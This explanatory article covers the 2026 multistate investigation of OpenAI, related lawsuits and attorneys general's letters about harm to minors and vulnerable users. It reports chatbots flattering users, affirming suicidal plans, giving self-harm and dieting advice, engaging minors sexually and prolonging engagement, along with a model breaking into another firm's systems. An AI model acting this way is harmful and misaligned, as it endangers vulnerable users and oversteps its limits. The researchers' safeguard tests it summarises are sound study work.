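# Minors, Teenagers and Seniors in the June 2026 Multistate Investigation of OpenAI

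## How state attorneys general investigate a company

On 12 June 2026, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, served a subpoena on OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, on behalf of a coalition of US states. The subpoena calls for internal documents on a wide range of subjects, including activities related to minors and seniors, according to an unnamed source cited in the Miami Herald's *OpenAI under investigation by group of state attorneys general, source says*. New York has not published the subpoena, and the coalition has announced no findings.

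A subpoena is a legally binding demand for documents or testimony, not an accusation. An attorney general is a state's chief legal officer. *Consumer Protection and State Attorneys General*, a Harvard Law School teaching text from Open Casebook, explains that every state and the District of Columbia has authorised its attorney general to enforce a consumer protection law, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. When several attorneys general share the work and the evidence, lawyers call it a multistate investigation, or "a multistate".

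### From first complaint to settlement

State attorneys general usually start investigating a company well before they serve a subpoena. Reuters' *Navigating Multistate State AG Investigations* (2026), a guide that defence lawyers wrote for companies under investigation, says that staff lawyers in different states talk on weekly calls and at conferences, and that a run of complaints, a whistleblower or a prominent news story gives them a common target. The staff read complaints, pose as ordinary customers and review the advertising. By the time they send a formal demand, according to the guide, the states often have a clear view of the case they mean to bring. Defence lawyers have an interest in stressing this because it is a reason to hire them early, but it fits the order of events here, as large groups of attorneys general wrote to AI companies in August and December 2025, months before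 New York served OpenAI.

One state or a few then take the lead. *Consumer Protection* (Stempson 2018), a chapter of the attorneys general's handbook, describes lead states, an executive committee and participating states, with the leads and the committee doing most of the work. There is no minimum number of members. State consumer protection divisions range from two people to 45, so this arrangement appeals to small offices.

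The coalition has no legal power of its own. Each attorney general keeps the power to sue or settle alone. The National Association of Attorneys General notes that if 40 of them settle with a company, there are 40 separate agreements. According to *Attorneys General Revisit the State of Multistates* (2023), a state can join or leave at any time, and some have sued while remaining in the group. Jim Tierney, a former attorney general of Maine, withdrew the state from multistate efforts he thought failed to protect the most vulnerable. A lawsuit by one member is therefore weak evidence that the joint inquiry has ended.

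The lead office has leverage because it can demand evidence before suing, while ordinary litigants mostly have to file a case first. In New York this power comes from at least two statutes. Section 63(12) of the New York Executive Law, *General Duties* (2025), lets the attorney general act against "repeated" or "persistent" fraud or illegality in business and issue subpoenas in connection with such a case. Its definition of fraud includes concealment and false promises. Section 349 of the New York General Business Law, *Unfair, deceptive, or abusive acts and practices unlawful* (2026), grants a similar subpoena power. It is not public which of them New York used for OpenAI.

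A company that objects can ask a court to quash or narrow the subpoena, and the attorney general can ask the court to enforce it. The court considered both motions in *Prestige Sewing Stores of Queens, Inc. v. Lefkowitz*, an older New York case. Most companies instead negotiate the subpoena's scope, meaning the issues, years, employees' files and search terms it covers. According to the Reuters guide, outright resistance rarely works and often damages a company's credibility with the states. After negotiating, the company hands over documents in batches. How much the states learn depends a good deal on this stage. *US state AGs' probe into ChatGPT adds to growing legal pressure* (Miller, 2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed on 15 June, three days into the investigation, that it was working with the offices of the attorneys general.

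Next, the states' lawyers review the evidence they have and develop theories of what the company did wrong. The company responds in meetings and written submissions. The states can then close the matter, settle or sue.

Settlements come in two main forms. In an assurance of discontinuance (called an assurance of voluntary compliance in some states), the company promises to stop a practice and the state files no complaint. If the company breaks the promise, the breach counts as initial proof that it violated the law. In a consent decree, the state files a complaint, and a company that breaks the decree risks contempt of court. Before suing under section 349, New York must normally give the company notice and five business days to argue against the suit.

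Multistate investigations are routine, and by 2021 the states were concluding 25 to 35 multistate settlements a year, according to the National Association of Attorneys General's *Multistate Consumer Protection Actions*. The largest, with the tobacco industry in 1998, covered 46 states. It has brought them more than $200 billion and banned tobacco marketing to young people. After the 2017 data breach at the credit bureau Equifax, fifty attorneys general obtained $425 million for consumers, $175 million for the states, and changes to the company's security practices nationwide. Changes in conduct can matter as much as the money, and they tend to extend beyond the states that settled because a company will rarely want to run a different product elsewhere.

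### What stays confidential

Almost none of this happens in public. The Associated Press emailed a dozen attorneys general the day after OpenAI received the subpoena and had heard nothing back, according to Condon's *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (2026). Even the coalition's membership is unclear. The Next Web (2026) reported 42 states, a figure that doesn't appear in the AP or Reuters stories. Forty-two attorneys general also signed the December 2025 letter, so either the same group is investigating or someone confused the letter with the investigation. The ABA Journal's *State attorneys general open investigation into OpenAI, company says*, relying on the New York Times, lists New York and Colorado among the leaders, while ConsumerAffairs' *States are probing OpenAI's impact on children and vulnerable users* lists New York and California.

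State law and agreements with companies can both keep parts of an investigation secret, as in the lawsuit Kentucky filed in January 2026 against the maker of Character.AI, an app on which people talk to artificial characters. The complaint and the papers filed with it appear together as the Kentucky Attorney General's *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2026). A Kentucky statute bars the attorney general from disclosing information from an investigation, except as far as law enforcement in the public interest requires. The state had also signed an agreement to redact anything the company marked confidential. So in the public version, one paragraph next to a passage on how the company counts its users by age is entirely redacted, and another breaks off just before describing a minor's complaint. Kentucky's lawyers told the court that without such assurances, companies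 and witnesses might withhold material in future. They took no position on whether the redacted passages should stay hidden.

The Reuters guide advises companies to get confidentiality terms from every participating state at the outset because public-records laws differ from state to state. An attorney general often has some choice about what to make public. In August 2026 Alabama opened its own investigation of OpenAI over an experimental model that had broken into another AI company's systems. The Alabama Attorney General's press release, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), linked to the subpoena. New York has not released a subpoena in this way. The public cannot see the exact wording of the June subpoena, what OpenAI has handed over, what limits it negotiated or what the states make of the documents, and the coalition's silence is not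 evidence for either side.

### What a state has to prove

State consumer protection laws vary in wording, but two ideas run through most of them.

Deception is the older and simpler claim. The state has to show that the company said or left out something that was likely to mislead a reasonable consumer on a point that mattered, which lawyers call a "material" point. Whether an app's age checks work would presumably be material to a parent deciding whether to let a child use it.

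A practice can be unfair even if the company made no false statement. Under New York's section 349, a practice is unfair if it "causes or is likely to cause substantial injury", people cannot reasonably avoid that injury, and benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. A chatbot company would probably fight hardest over whether the benefits outweigh the injury, because very many people find the product useful and only a small share report serious harm. Kentucky's complaint also relies on an older, looser test, which treats a practice as unfair if it offends public policy or is "immoral, unethical, oppressive, or unscrupulous".

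New York's attorney general has been able to use the unfairness test only since 17 February 2026, four months before the OpenAI subpoena. Until then, the state's main consumer statute banned only deception, which made it one of the narrower ones in the country, according to the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *New York Expands Consumer Protection Law Giving the AG Broader Powers* (2026). Under the amendment, the FAIR Business Practices Act, the attorney general no longer has to show that an unfair practice also deceived anyone, according to Skadden's *Businesses Beware* (2026). Private plaintiffs still have to show deception. Much of the conduct that families have complained about predates the amendment, so New York may have to rely on deception claims for that conduct.

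The same amendment added a ban on "abusive" practices, which seems well suited to protecting young or confused customers. A practice is abusive if, among other things, it takes unreasonable advantage of a person's poor understanding of a product's risks, inability to protect their own interests, or reasonable reliance on the company to act for them. No court has yet decided how that applies to a chatbot. Under section 349, a company has a complete defence if it complies with a federal agency's rules covering the practice.

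The state can do all of this without producing an injured customer. A private person suing under section 349 must have been injured by a deceptive act, but the attorney general sues in the name of the people of the state and may do so when a company "has engaged in or is about to engage in" an unlawful practice. The purpose is to stop the practice. The National Association of Attorneys General's *Consumer Protection 101* makes clear that the attorney general does not represent individual consumers, even when the office wins money for them.

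In chatbot cases, parents who sue over a child's death have to show that the chatbot helped to cause it, which is hard when the child was already unwell. A state alleging deception can leave that question open and prove that the company's public account of its product was misleading. A state alleging unfairness does have to address injury, but it can point to likely harm across many users. If the state wants restitution, it also has to show that somebody lost something the court can order returned.

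### Kentucky's complaint against Character.AI

Kentucky was the first state to sue over harm from a chatbot, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids' Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026). The defendants are Character Technologies and its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas. The claims that follow are Kentucky's allegations, which the state would have to prove.

The deception claim starts with a list of public statements by the company and its executives. Shazeer said in January 2023 that the product would be "super super helpful" to lonely or depressed people. About a year later, the company promised on its website that the product "should never produce responses that are likely to harm users or others". The current chief executive, Karandeep Anand, spoke in October 2025 of building the "safest AI platform on the planet for entertainment purposes".

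Kentucky contrasts these with its allegations that the chatbots told children they were real, drew minors into sexual conversations and encouraged self-harm, and that some carried labels such as "psychologist" or "therapist". The state also alleges that the company never told Kentuckians that its chatbots might behave this way, or that it had no effective means of checking ages, although it held data on the risks that neither parents nor governments could see. Part of that case rests on documents the company gave the attorney general during the investigation.

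Some of the statements are better evidence than others. Courts tend to treat a vague boast as sales talk that no sensible customer relies on, and "safest on the planet" may well be one. A statement of what the product should never do is easier to check against the chat logs.

Safety improvements did not end the company's legal trouble either. In March 2025 it announced a tool that shows parents how much time a teenager spends on the app and with which characters. Kentucky cites press reports that a child could avoid the tool by changing the email address on the account. Under this theory, every new safeguard also makes a claim about safety that a state can check. In its reply to the June subpoena, OpenAI pointed to its age-estimation software and parental tools, and states can check those claims too.

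Kentucky also pleads unfairness, along with privacy violations and unjust enrichment. It wants the court to stop the practices, make the company give up its gains from them, and impose a civil penalty of $2,000 for each wilful violation. The app has over 20 million monthly users, so the total could be large, depending on what counts as one violation.

In its complaint, Kentucky also tries to pre-empt the defence that online companies usually raise first, section 230 of the federal Communications Decency Act, which protects websites from liability for what other people post. Kentucky argues that a chatbot's replies are the company's own product. Two defence lawyers called the complaint a template that other states could adapt to their own statutes in Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026).

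### Minors, seniors and a chatbot that agrees

A minor is a person under 18. ChatGPT's terms require users to be at least 13, and those under 18 need a parent's or guardian's permission. The federal children's privacy law restricts the collection of personal information only from children under 13. "Teenager" therefore means a user aged 13 to 17, the age range covered by OpenAI's principles for younger users.

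The definition of "senior" is less settled. Statutes set the line at different ages, often 60 or 65, and some states allow a higher penalty when the person harmed is above it. Press reports of the June subpoena give no age. A vulnerable user is anyone at greater risk of harm from a chatbot because of age, illness, distress or isolation, so the term can include a 40-year-old who looks healthy but is temporarily distressed. Stempson lists harm to vulnerable populations among the factors an attorney general's office may weigh when it decides which cases to take.

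Sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of truth or their safety, is relevant to minors, teenagers and seniors alike. It arises at least partly because developers train models using people's ratings of replies, and people tend to rate agreement highly.

Suppose a 15-year-old girl tells a chatbot that her friends have not answered her since Friday, that they obviously hate her, and that she is finished with all of them. A sycophantic chatbot replies that she is seeing the situation clearly, that she deserves better, and that it will always be there to listen. The reply is not rude or obviously dangerous, but it endorses her guess when the chatbot has no other information about the friends, and it offers the chatbot as their replacement. A better reply would say that friends can go quiet over a weekend for many ordinary reasons and suggest that she call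 one of them.

An adult with a full life might dismiss a chatbot's bad reply or hear the opposite from a colleague. Teenagers tend to doubt a chatbot's accuracy and motives less than adults do, and so trust it more readily, according to an American Psychological Association warning quoted by Bloomberg Government. Isolated people lack a colleague to contradict the chatbot. If an older woman with failing memory becomes convinced that her daughter is stealing from her, a chatbot that agrees, and will keep agreeing, may be the only source she still trusts.

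## Up to late 2025: tests and lawsuits about harm to teenagers

In the summer and autumn of 2025, most of what the public learned about teenagers and ChatGPT came from two advocacy groups, OpenAI, and families suing the company. All had an interest in how the evidence looked, and none could say how often the chatbot leaves teenagers worse off. Attorneys general began writing to chatbot companies in the same months.

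### How many teenagers use AI companions

Common Sense Media, a US nonprofit that advises families on technology, surveyed a representative sample of 1,060 teenagers aged 13 to 17 in April and May 2025. It asked about "AI companions", meaning chatbots that people talk to for company, advice or role-play. The survey found that 72% had used one and 52% were regular users, according to CSBA's *Report explains how and why teens are using AI companions*, a summary for California school boards. The regular users included the 21% of teenagers who talked to a companion a few times a week and the 13% who did so daily. Common Sense Media's press release, *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025), called the use of companions "mainstream teen behavior".

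The 72% figure is less certain than it looks because teenagers could interpret the survey's definition of a companion differently. Common Sense Media's full report, *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025), reproduces the definition, which named Character.AI and Replika, added that ChatGPT or Claude could count when someone used them as companions, and excluded homework helpers. A girl who asks ChatGPT for help with an essay and then complains to it about her day could answer either way. Robb, a researcher at Common Sense, told Education Week (2025) that the percentage was high enough to make him wonder whether some teenagers had confused companions with ordinary chatbots, though he still thought that a lot of them were using companions. The wording is a bigger concern than sampling error, which is about three percentage points either way for a survey of this size. The survey was also taken at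 a single point in time, so it cannot establish whether talking to a companion every day left the 13% who did so better or worse off.

In June 2026 Common Sense Media (2026) published a survey of 1,204 children aged 9 to 17, of whom 86% used AI of some kind and nearly a quarter used it every day. Comparing this survey with the earlier one does not show a trend, because these children were younger on average and the question was about any AI. More than four in ten of them said no parent or guardian had ever talked with them about AI safety, which is a problem for any protection that relies on parental controls.

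### Researchers posing as 13-year-olds

The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Fake friend* (2025), published in August, tested what ChatGPT tells teenagers in trouble, which neither survey examined. Researchers opened accounts for three invented 13-year-olds, one each for mental health, eating disorders and substance abuse. They worked through a fixed list of 20 prompts with each persona and recorded the screen for up to two hours. They received harmful content within minutes of opening an account. ChatGPT did not verify ages or record the parental consent that its terms require.

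Associated Press reporters reviewed more than three hours of these conversations. They found that ChatGPT usually began with a warning but then gave detailed, personalised plans for drug use, extreme dieting or self-injury, according to PBS News' *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide* (2025). This matters when counting safe replies, because a reply can include the right helpline number and still give harmful advice further down.

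A chatbot can answer the same question differently each time, so a few bad replies might not be typical. The researchers therefore repeated their 60 prompts and collected 1,200 replies, an average of 20 per prompt. They classed 638 of them (53%) as harmful. Education Week (2025) reported in August that the chatbot followed up about 300 of those harmful replies (47%) with a message that encouraged further harmful behaviour.

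The 53% is a failure rate on prompts that researchers wrote to look for failures. It does not measure how often a real 13-year-old gets a harmful reply, since most teenagers ask about other things. The researchers also decided what counted as harmful, and the Center for Countering Digital Hate lists public campaigns and policy advocacy among its methods. The AP's review gives some reassurance that the worst replies were real, though it covered three hours of conversation, a small part of the total.

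The test would have been stronger with two comparisons. Sending the same prompts from adult accounts would have shown whether ChatGPT treated a child any differently, and entering them in a search engine would have shown how much of the material was already easy to find. But an ordinary search engine would not have written a diet plan based on a particular girl's weight and worries.

A state alleging deception could still use the recordings, because they show that someone with an account for a 13-year-old could get past ChatGPT's protections without special skill. But the test was of ChatGPT in mid-2025. OpenAI changed both the default model and its safeguards within months, so the 53% figure can't be assumed to hold for the models of 2026.

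### OpenAI's estimates of users in distress

OpenAI, unlike outsiders, could measure how often real users show signs of crisis. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*, which OpenAI published on 27 October 2025, gives estimates of this and scores for how well its models handled such conversations. The scores come from automated grading of more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each category.

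| Sign that OpenAI looked for | Share of users in a given week | Replies meeting OpenAI's standard: earlier GPT-5 | After the October update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 77% | 91% |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 27% | 92% |
| Possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 50% | 97% |

ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% comes to over a million people a week (Çelebi, 2025, *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts*). Similarly, 0.07% is about 560,000. The groups overlap, so the figures can't be added together.

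OpenAI did not break the estimates down by age, so people outside the company do not know how many of the million were teenagers. A subpoena about minors could uncover an age breakdown.

The estimates are also less certain than their two decimal places suggest, as OpenAI acknowledged. Its detection system has to accept some false alarms to catch enough real cases, and when a condition is rare, false alarms can outnumber the real cases it catches. If 10 in every 10,000 users were planning suicide, a system that caught eight of them and wrongly flagged one in a thousand of the other users would flag about 18 people, ten of whom would be false alarms. The system can also miss real cases because some people hide what they intend.

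Any product with 800 million users has many unhappy ones, so a high count of distressed users does not show that ChatGPT caused their distress. How the chatbot responded to them is more informative, and the record on that is mixed. OpenAI estimated that replies falling short of its standard on suicide and self-harm had dropped by 65% in real use. Clinicians it recruited found 52% fewer undesirable answers than from GPT-4o, an older model, in difficult conversations about suicide. But those clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, and OpenAI wrote the standard, chose the cases and reported the results.

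Even so, the "before" column is awkward for OpenAI. A model released in August 2025 fell short in nearly a quarter of the test conversations about suicide and nearly three-quarters of those about psychosis, mania and similar conditions. OpenAI had deliberately made these conversations difficult. The model would do better in ordinary conversations, but some of those would resemble the difficult ones.

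### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from Orange County, California, died by suicide in April 2025. On 26 August his parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco over his death. Families had been bringing such claims against Character.AI since October 2024, but this was the first against OpenAI.

The family's case relies heavily on Adam's conversations with ChatGPT. According to the Tech Justice Law Project (2025), which helped bring the suit, he began with homework, and over several months the chatbot "validated, encouraged and assisted" him in planning his death. The Raines allege in their complaint that ChatGPT moved into "the role of confidant and therapist". They say that OpenAI could detect dangerous conversations, redirect users and flag messages for human review, and that it documented the themes of Adam's conversations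 in detail but never stopped them. They add that it used the same kind of technology to block requests for copyrighted material, as Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* reported.

The copyright comparison is good rhetoric but only fair evidence, because recognising the lyrics of a famous song is easier than telling a suicidal boy from one writing a story about a suicidal boy. The comparison does suggest that OpenAI could interrupt a conversation when it chose to. The family's point about documentation seems stronger. If the company's software had already labelled these conversations as being about self-harm, difficulty in recognising them is a weak excuse.

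In October the family also alleged that OpenAI had relaxed its safeguards in the months before Adam died by revising its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Relaxed Self-Harm Safeguards Before Suicide, Suit Says* (2025) reports the family's claim that a revision two months before his death removed suicide and self-harm from a list in that document. Ostrovsky (2025) reported that, according to the family's lawyers, this changed the case from one about reckless indifference to one about intentional misconduct, which could raise the damages. It is easy to check whether the wording of a public document changed, but much harder to establish whether the change altered what the model said to Adam, since the document only describes the intended behaviour and the model's actual behaviour depends on its training.

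In the *First Amended Complaint*, the Raines claim that ChatGPT was defectively designed and that OpenAI failed to warn users, was negligent in both respects, and broke California's unfair competition law. The last claim overlaps with the states' authority because California's attorney general can enforce the same law.

OpenAI responded on the day the suit was filed with a blog post, *Helping people when they need it most*. The company acknowledged that ChatGPT could give an answer that went against its safeguards, and said it was working to keep them reliable in long conversations. It also conceded that its software had sometimes let through content it should have blocked, usually because the software rated the content as less serious than it was. These statements are about the product in general and are not admissions about Adam Raine, but they make it hard for OpenAI to deny that the weakness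 the family describes exists.

### The seven suits of November 2025

On 6 November 2025 the Tech Justice Law Project and the Social Media Victims Law Center, a Seattle law firm, filed seven more suits against OpenAI and Altman in California. Four concern people who died: Amaurie Lacey, 17; Zane Shamblin, 23; Joe Ceccanti, 48; and Joshua Enneking, whose age the plaintiffs' court papers give as both 26 and 32. Parents brought three of these suits and Ceccanti's wife brought the fourth.

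The other three plaintiffs survived and sued on their own behalf. Jacob Irwin, 30, says that the chatbot's flattery fed a delusional disorder and that he spent 63 days in hospital. Hannah Madden, 32, says it urged her to leave her job and withdraw from her family in the name of a spiritual awakening. Allan Brooks, a 48-year-old Canadian entrepreneur, says it drew him into paranoia and financial ruin, although he had no earlier mental illness.

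Of the eight people in these suits and the Raines' suit, only Adam Raine and Amaurie Lacey were minors. Any age limits that a state or a company proposes as the remedy would have done nothing for the other six, who were adults.

All eight suits concern GPT-4o, and the plaintiffs blame much the same design choices. In the petition attached to the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), they cite a memory that stored intimate details, human-like mannerisms that conveyed empathy, heightened sycophancy, a tendency to prolong conversations, and availability at any hour. The Tech Justice Law Project (2025) added that OpenAI had rushed GPT-4o to release without proper testing. The lawyer Matthew Bergman told Fortune (2025) that the product was meant "to blur the line between tool and companion" to win users and market share.

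The claim about long conversations has the best support, since OpenAI had conceded the weakness in August. A chatbot writes each reply based on the conversation so far. After hundreds of messages, that conversation may be mostly the user's despair and the chatbot's sympathetic answers, so a brief instruction to steer people towards help may have less influence on the reply. By October, OpenAI reported that its latest models were more than 95% reliable in a new set of difficult long conversations, which suggests that the problem was at least partly fixable.

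It is less clear that memory contributed to the harm. TechRepublic's *Seven More Lawsuits Allege ChatGPT Drove Suicides, Psychosis* reports the plaintiffs' claim that the feature let ChatGPT remember a person's vulnerabilities and tailor its replies to keep that person engaged. But a chatbot without memory would not know that a user had spoken of suicide the day before. In August 2025 OpenAI was still researching how to make its models respond appropriately when someone expressed suicidal intent in one chat and then opened another. If the plaintiffs are right, ChatGPT remembered enough to seem like a friend but had no reliable way to carry a warning sign from one chat to the next.

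Human-like warmth is harder still to judge. The plaintiffs argue that it leads people to treat software as a therapist or close friend, though no qualified person is replying. But a frightened teenager might stop talking to a colder chatbot before it could suggest calling anyone. Whether warmth is harmful probably depends on whether it encourages teenagers to turn to their parents or makes their parents seem unnecessary.

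The claims that OpenAI hurried the release and built these features to increase engagement are about what employees knew and decided. The evidence would be test results, emails and launch schedules, since chat records cannot settle either claim. The families can demand this material through their lawsuits and the states can subpoena it, which is one reason the two sets of proceedings are relevant to each other.

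### The cases in California since then

The seven plaintiffs asked the court to assign their suits and the Raines' to one judge, a step California calls coordination. The judge would handle the evidence and legal arguments the cases share, but the cases would stay separate and each could still have its own trial. The plaintiffs' lawyers expected to question at least 20 company employees, who might otherwise have had to testify repeatedly.

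OpenAI supported the request, while Matthew Raine and First County Bank, a plaintiff in one of the newer cases, opposed it. On 3 February 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy granted the request for 12 cases and paused all of them until a coordinating judge was in place. The Raines' objection was understandable, because they had filed more than two months before the others and the order tied their case to a group that was still growing.

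*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Tech Justice Law, which had helped bring the first suit under an earlier name, filed four more with other lawyers and expected them to join the coordinated proceeding. By 1 December the proceeding had grown to 33 suits before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026), from the local news site Focal News.

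The main legal dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. Someone injured by a defective product can win without proving that the maker was careless, a rule called strict liability. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, to which strict liability does not apply. If the courts agree, the families would have to prove negligence, meaning that the company failed to take reasonable care. The families reply that a choice such as putting emotional intimacy ahead of safety is a design defect. On 1 December 2026, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths*, they were still waiting to learn whether OpenAI could be held legally responsible.

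One of the October suits concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Rabieh in Lebanon, who died by suicide in April 2026, well after OpenAI's improvements. He had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in 2023, when he was 13 at most. His family alleges that after he mentioned a book about Marcus Aurelius, the chatbot took on the role of a philosophy mentor and produced "dark philosophical statements" to hold his interest. They also say it neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services when he spoke of suicide. If the records confirm this, the failures continued after GPT-4o. A single case cannot show whether they became rarer, but OpenAI's own figures suggest they did.

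### Did the chatbot cause the deaths?

Chat records give courts better evidence about a person's last months than they usually have. They preserve the exact words on both sides and when each message was sent. A court can use them to establish whether ChatGPT offered a helpline, how many hours a boy spent talking to it, whether it discouraged him from confiding in his mother, and whether a safeguard failed.

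They cannot show what he would have done without the chatbot. Much of what bears on a suicide happens outside the chat, in illness, sleep, family, school and friendships, and he may not have mentioned any of it. Lawyers also chose the passages quoted in the press from what may be thousands of messages. The same record might contain dozens of replies urging him to get help, and a jury would need to see those too.

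Sycophancy also makes the chat records harder to interpret. A chatbot that mirrors its users will give bleak replies to bleak users, so the records of people who later died would contain bleak replies even if the replies had no effect. But mirroring might also do harm, because the chatbot could agree with a despairing person when everyone else would object. Mathias Habib's father told KQED that the words "eudaimonia" (roughly, a life well lived) and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. Anyone with the records can check that count, but it doesn't show whether the philosophy darkened the boy's mood or he was drawn to it because his mood was already dark.

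For that reason, a passage in a chat record is fairly strong evidence of influence if the chatbot brought up something the user had not mentioned and the user then acted on it. The evidence is weaker if the chatbot only agreed with a plan the user already had, though agreement can sway a person who is wavering.

The number of lawsuits is weak evidence of how often any of this happens. Suppose that 10 in every 100,000 people die by suicide each year for reasons unrelated to chatbots, which is close to the world average. Among 800 million users, that would be 80,000 deaths a year, and many of those people would have used ChatGPT shortly beforehand. Thirty-three suits are compatible with ChatGPT causing thousands of deaths or very few. Some suicides are expected by chance among so many users, but that doesn't excuse or explain replies that help a user plan one.

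A comparison group would help show what would have happened without chatbots. Researchers could match teenagers who died or were hospitalised after a suicide attempt with others of the same age and psychiatric history, then compare how heavily each group had used chatbots. But the most troubled teenagers may turn to a chatbot because they are troubled, and matching on medical records will not entirely remove that bias.

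OpenAI could get better evidence by giving a new model to a randomly chosen group of users before the rest. The two groups should then be alike in everything except the model, so any later difference in crises would be hard to attribute to the users. The October 2025 figures similarly compare different models' replies, but they do not measure what happened to the people who received them.

To detect a 20% rise in a death rate of 10 per 100,000 by the usual statistical standards, such a study would need to follow more than four million people in each group for a year. Academics cannot easily do this, but a company with hundreds of millions of users might, if it could link its records to health data with people's consent. It could instead study more common outcomes, such as later signs of suicidal intent. The study would also include people whom ChatGPT persuaded to call a friend or a doctor.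 They have no reason to sue, so they appear in none of the court files.

Even a good study would not settle the individual cases. Courts generally ask whether a product can cause a kind of harm and then, separately, whether it caused that harm to the person in the case. In California, the product need not be the only cause as long as it was a "substantial factor", so a history of depression would not by itself defeat a family's claim. The family would still have to persuade a jury that the conversations made a real difference, and the chat records, read in full, are likely to be the best evidence either side has.

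## August to December 2025: attorneys general write to chatbot companies

US attorneys general sent OpenAI three letters about chatbot safety between August and December 2025, and sent two of them to its competitors as well. Because New York has not published its subpoena, these letters are the fullest public account of the harms the states were concerned about.

### August: Meta's chatbots and children

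The first letter went to 13 companies on 25 August 2025, the day before the Raines sued OpenAI. The recipients ranged from Apple, Google and Microsoft to small firms that sell artificial companions, such as Chai AI and Nomi AI. The copy published by the National Association of Attorneys General (2025) has 44 signatures. Two of them are from American Samoa and the Northern Mariana Islands, although *Attorney General Skrmetti Leads 44 States* (2025), a press release from the Tennessee Attorney General, one of the lead offices, counts all 44 as states.

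The letter is mostly about Meta, and OpenAI appears only in the list of addresses. Reuters had reported on internal documents in which Meta approved chatbots that would "flirt and engage in romantic roleplay with children" as young as eight. The letter was the second complaint about Meta in three months, after 28 attorneys general demanded answers from the company in May over sexual content, according to the Tennessee Attorney General's *TN Attorney General Skrmetti Joins Coalition Urging Meta to Protect Kids* (2025). The August letter also cites lawsuits against Google and Character.AI.

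The attorneys general argued that because companies profit from children's use of their products, they owe children legal duties as consumers. They added that conduct that would be unlawful if a person did it is not excusable just because a machine does it. They set no deadline and asked for no particular safeguard, and the National Association of Attorneys General described the letter as a notification that proposed no specific enforcement action. They wrote that "Don't hurt kids" was "an easy bright line". The line is easy to apply to sexual role-play with an eight-year-old, but much less so to a chatbot that spends two hours sympathising with a lonely teenager.

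Meta called the examples in its document "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and said it had removed them, Quartz reported. The company declined to comment on the letter. It introduced controls meant to stop its chatbots from talking to teenagers about self-harm, disordered eating or inappropriate romance, according to WHYY's *Attorneys general warn OpenAI and other tech companies to improve chatbot safety*.

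In December, the attorneys general alleged that chatbots normalised eating disorders and encouraged drug use. Some later accounts overstate what the August letter contains. Bloomberg Government's timeline, for example, dates these allegations to August.

### September: California, Delaware and OpenAI's restructuring

Rob Bonta of California and Kathy Jennings of Delaware signed the August letter, and they had authority over OpenAI that the other signatories lacked. OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit corporation with the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. Delaware's attorney general represents the people a nonprofit is supposed to benefit, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general supervises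 charitable assets in that state, including those of nonprofits incorporated elsewhere, and OpenAI is based in San Francisco.

Jennings had opened a review of OpenAI's proposed restructuring in October 2024, when the company planned to end its nonprofit's oversight of the for-profit business. OpenAI dropped that plan in May 2025 after talks with both offices. It then proposed to keep the nonprofit in control and turn the for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, whose directors have to consider a public mission as well as the shareholders. The new plan could go ahead only if neither office objected.

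In early September Bonta and Jennings met OpenAI's legal team in Wilmington, Delaware, and on the Friday of that week they wrote to the company's chair, Bret Taylor. They cited the suicide of a young Californian and a murder-suicide in Connecticut, and wrote that "whatever safeguards were in place did not work." They told OpenAI that its charitable mission already required it to deploy AI safely. *Too Much Chatter?* (Singer, Stempson and colleagues, 2025) quotes their statement that the restructuring "is subject to review". The Financial Times' *OpenAI pressed on safety after deaths of ChatGPT users* reported that safety had to improve before they would sign off.

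A company can fight a consumer protection suit for years. But in September OpenAI wanted the states' approval of its corporate structure, so delay hurt the company more than the states, and neither attorney general's office had to prove anything in court. But a review of corporate structure is a clumsy way to change what a chatbot tells teenagers, and the states lose most of their leverage once they give approval.

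OpenAI did not immediately comment on the letter. Later that month Bonta said he had spoken with Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders and was "encouraged", according to Insurance Journal's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025). He thought the company was making changes quickly.

The agreement followed on 27 October, the same day OpenAI published its estimates of how many users were in distress. One of the 28 clauses in the memorandum released by the California Attorney General (2025) concerns teenagers, and in it OpenAI promises to "continue to undertake measures to mitigate risks to teens and others". The clause specifies no measures and no way to tell whether OpenAI has broken the promise. The word "continue" also suggests the company was already doing what it agreed to do.

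The governance provisions are firmer. The nonprofit's safety committee can halt the release of a model, and the new corporation's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits, when deciding safety and security issues. Senior managers must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter. Jennings announced much the same governance terms the next day, but no commitment specifically about teenagers.

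California gave up little in return beyond its objection to the restructuring. The memorandum preserves both sides' rights in any other litigation, so the state could still investigate OpenAI under its consumer protection laws. Pressure from the attorneys general may have achieved more through the changes OpenAI made to ChatGPT that autumn than through the memorandum, but OpenAI was also defending the Raines' lawsuit, and it is hard to tell how much each contributed to the changes.

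### December: sycophancy and "delusional outputs"

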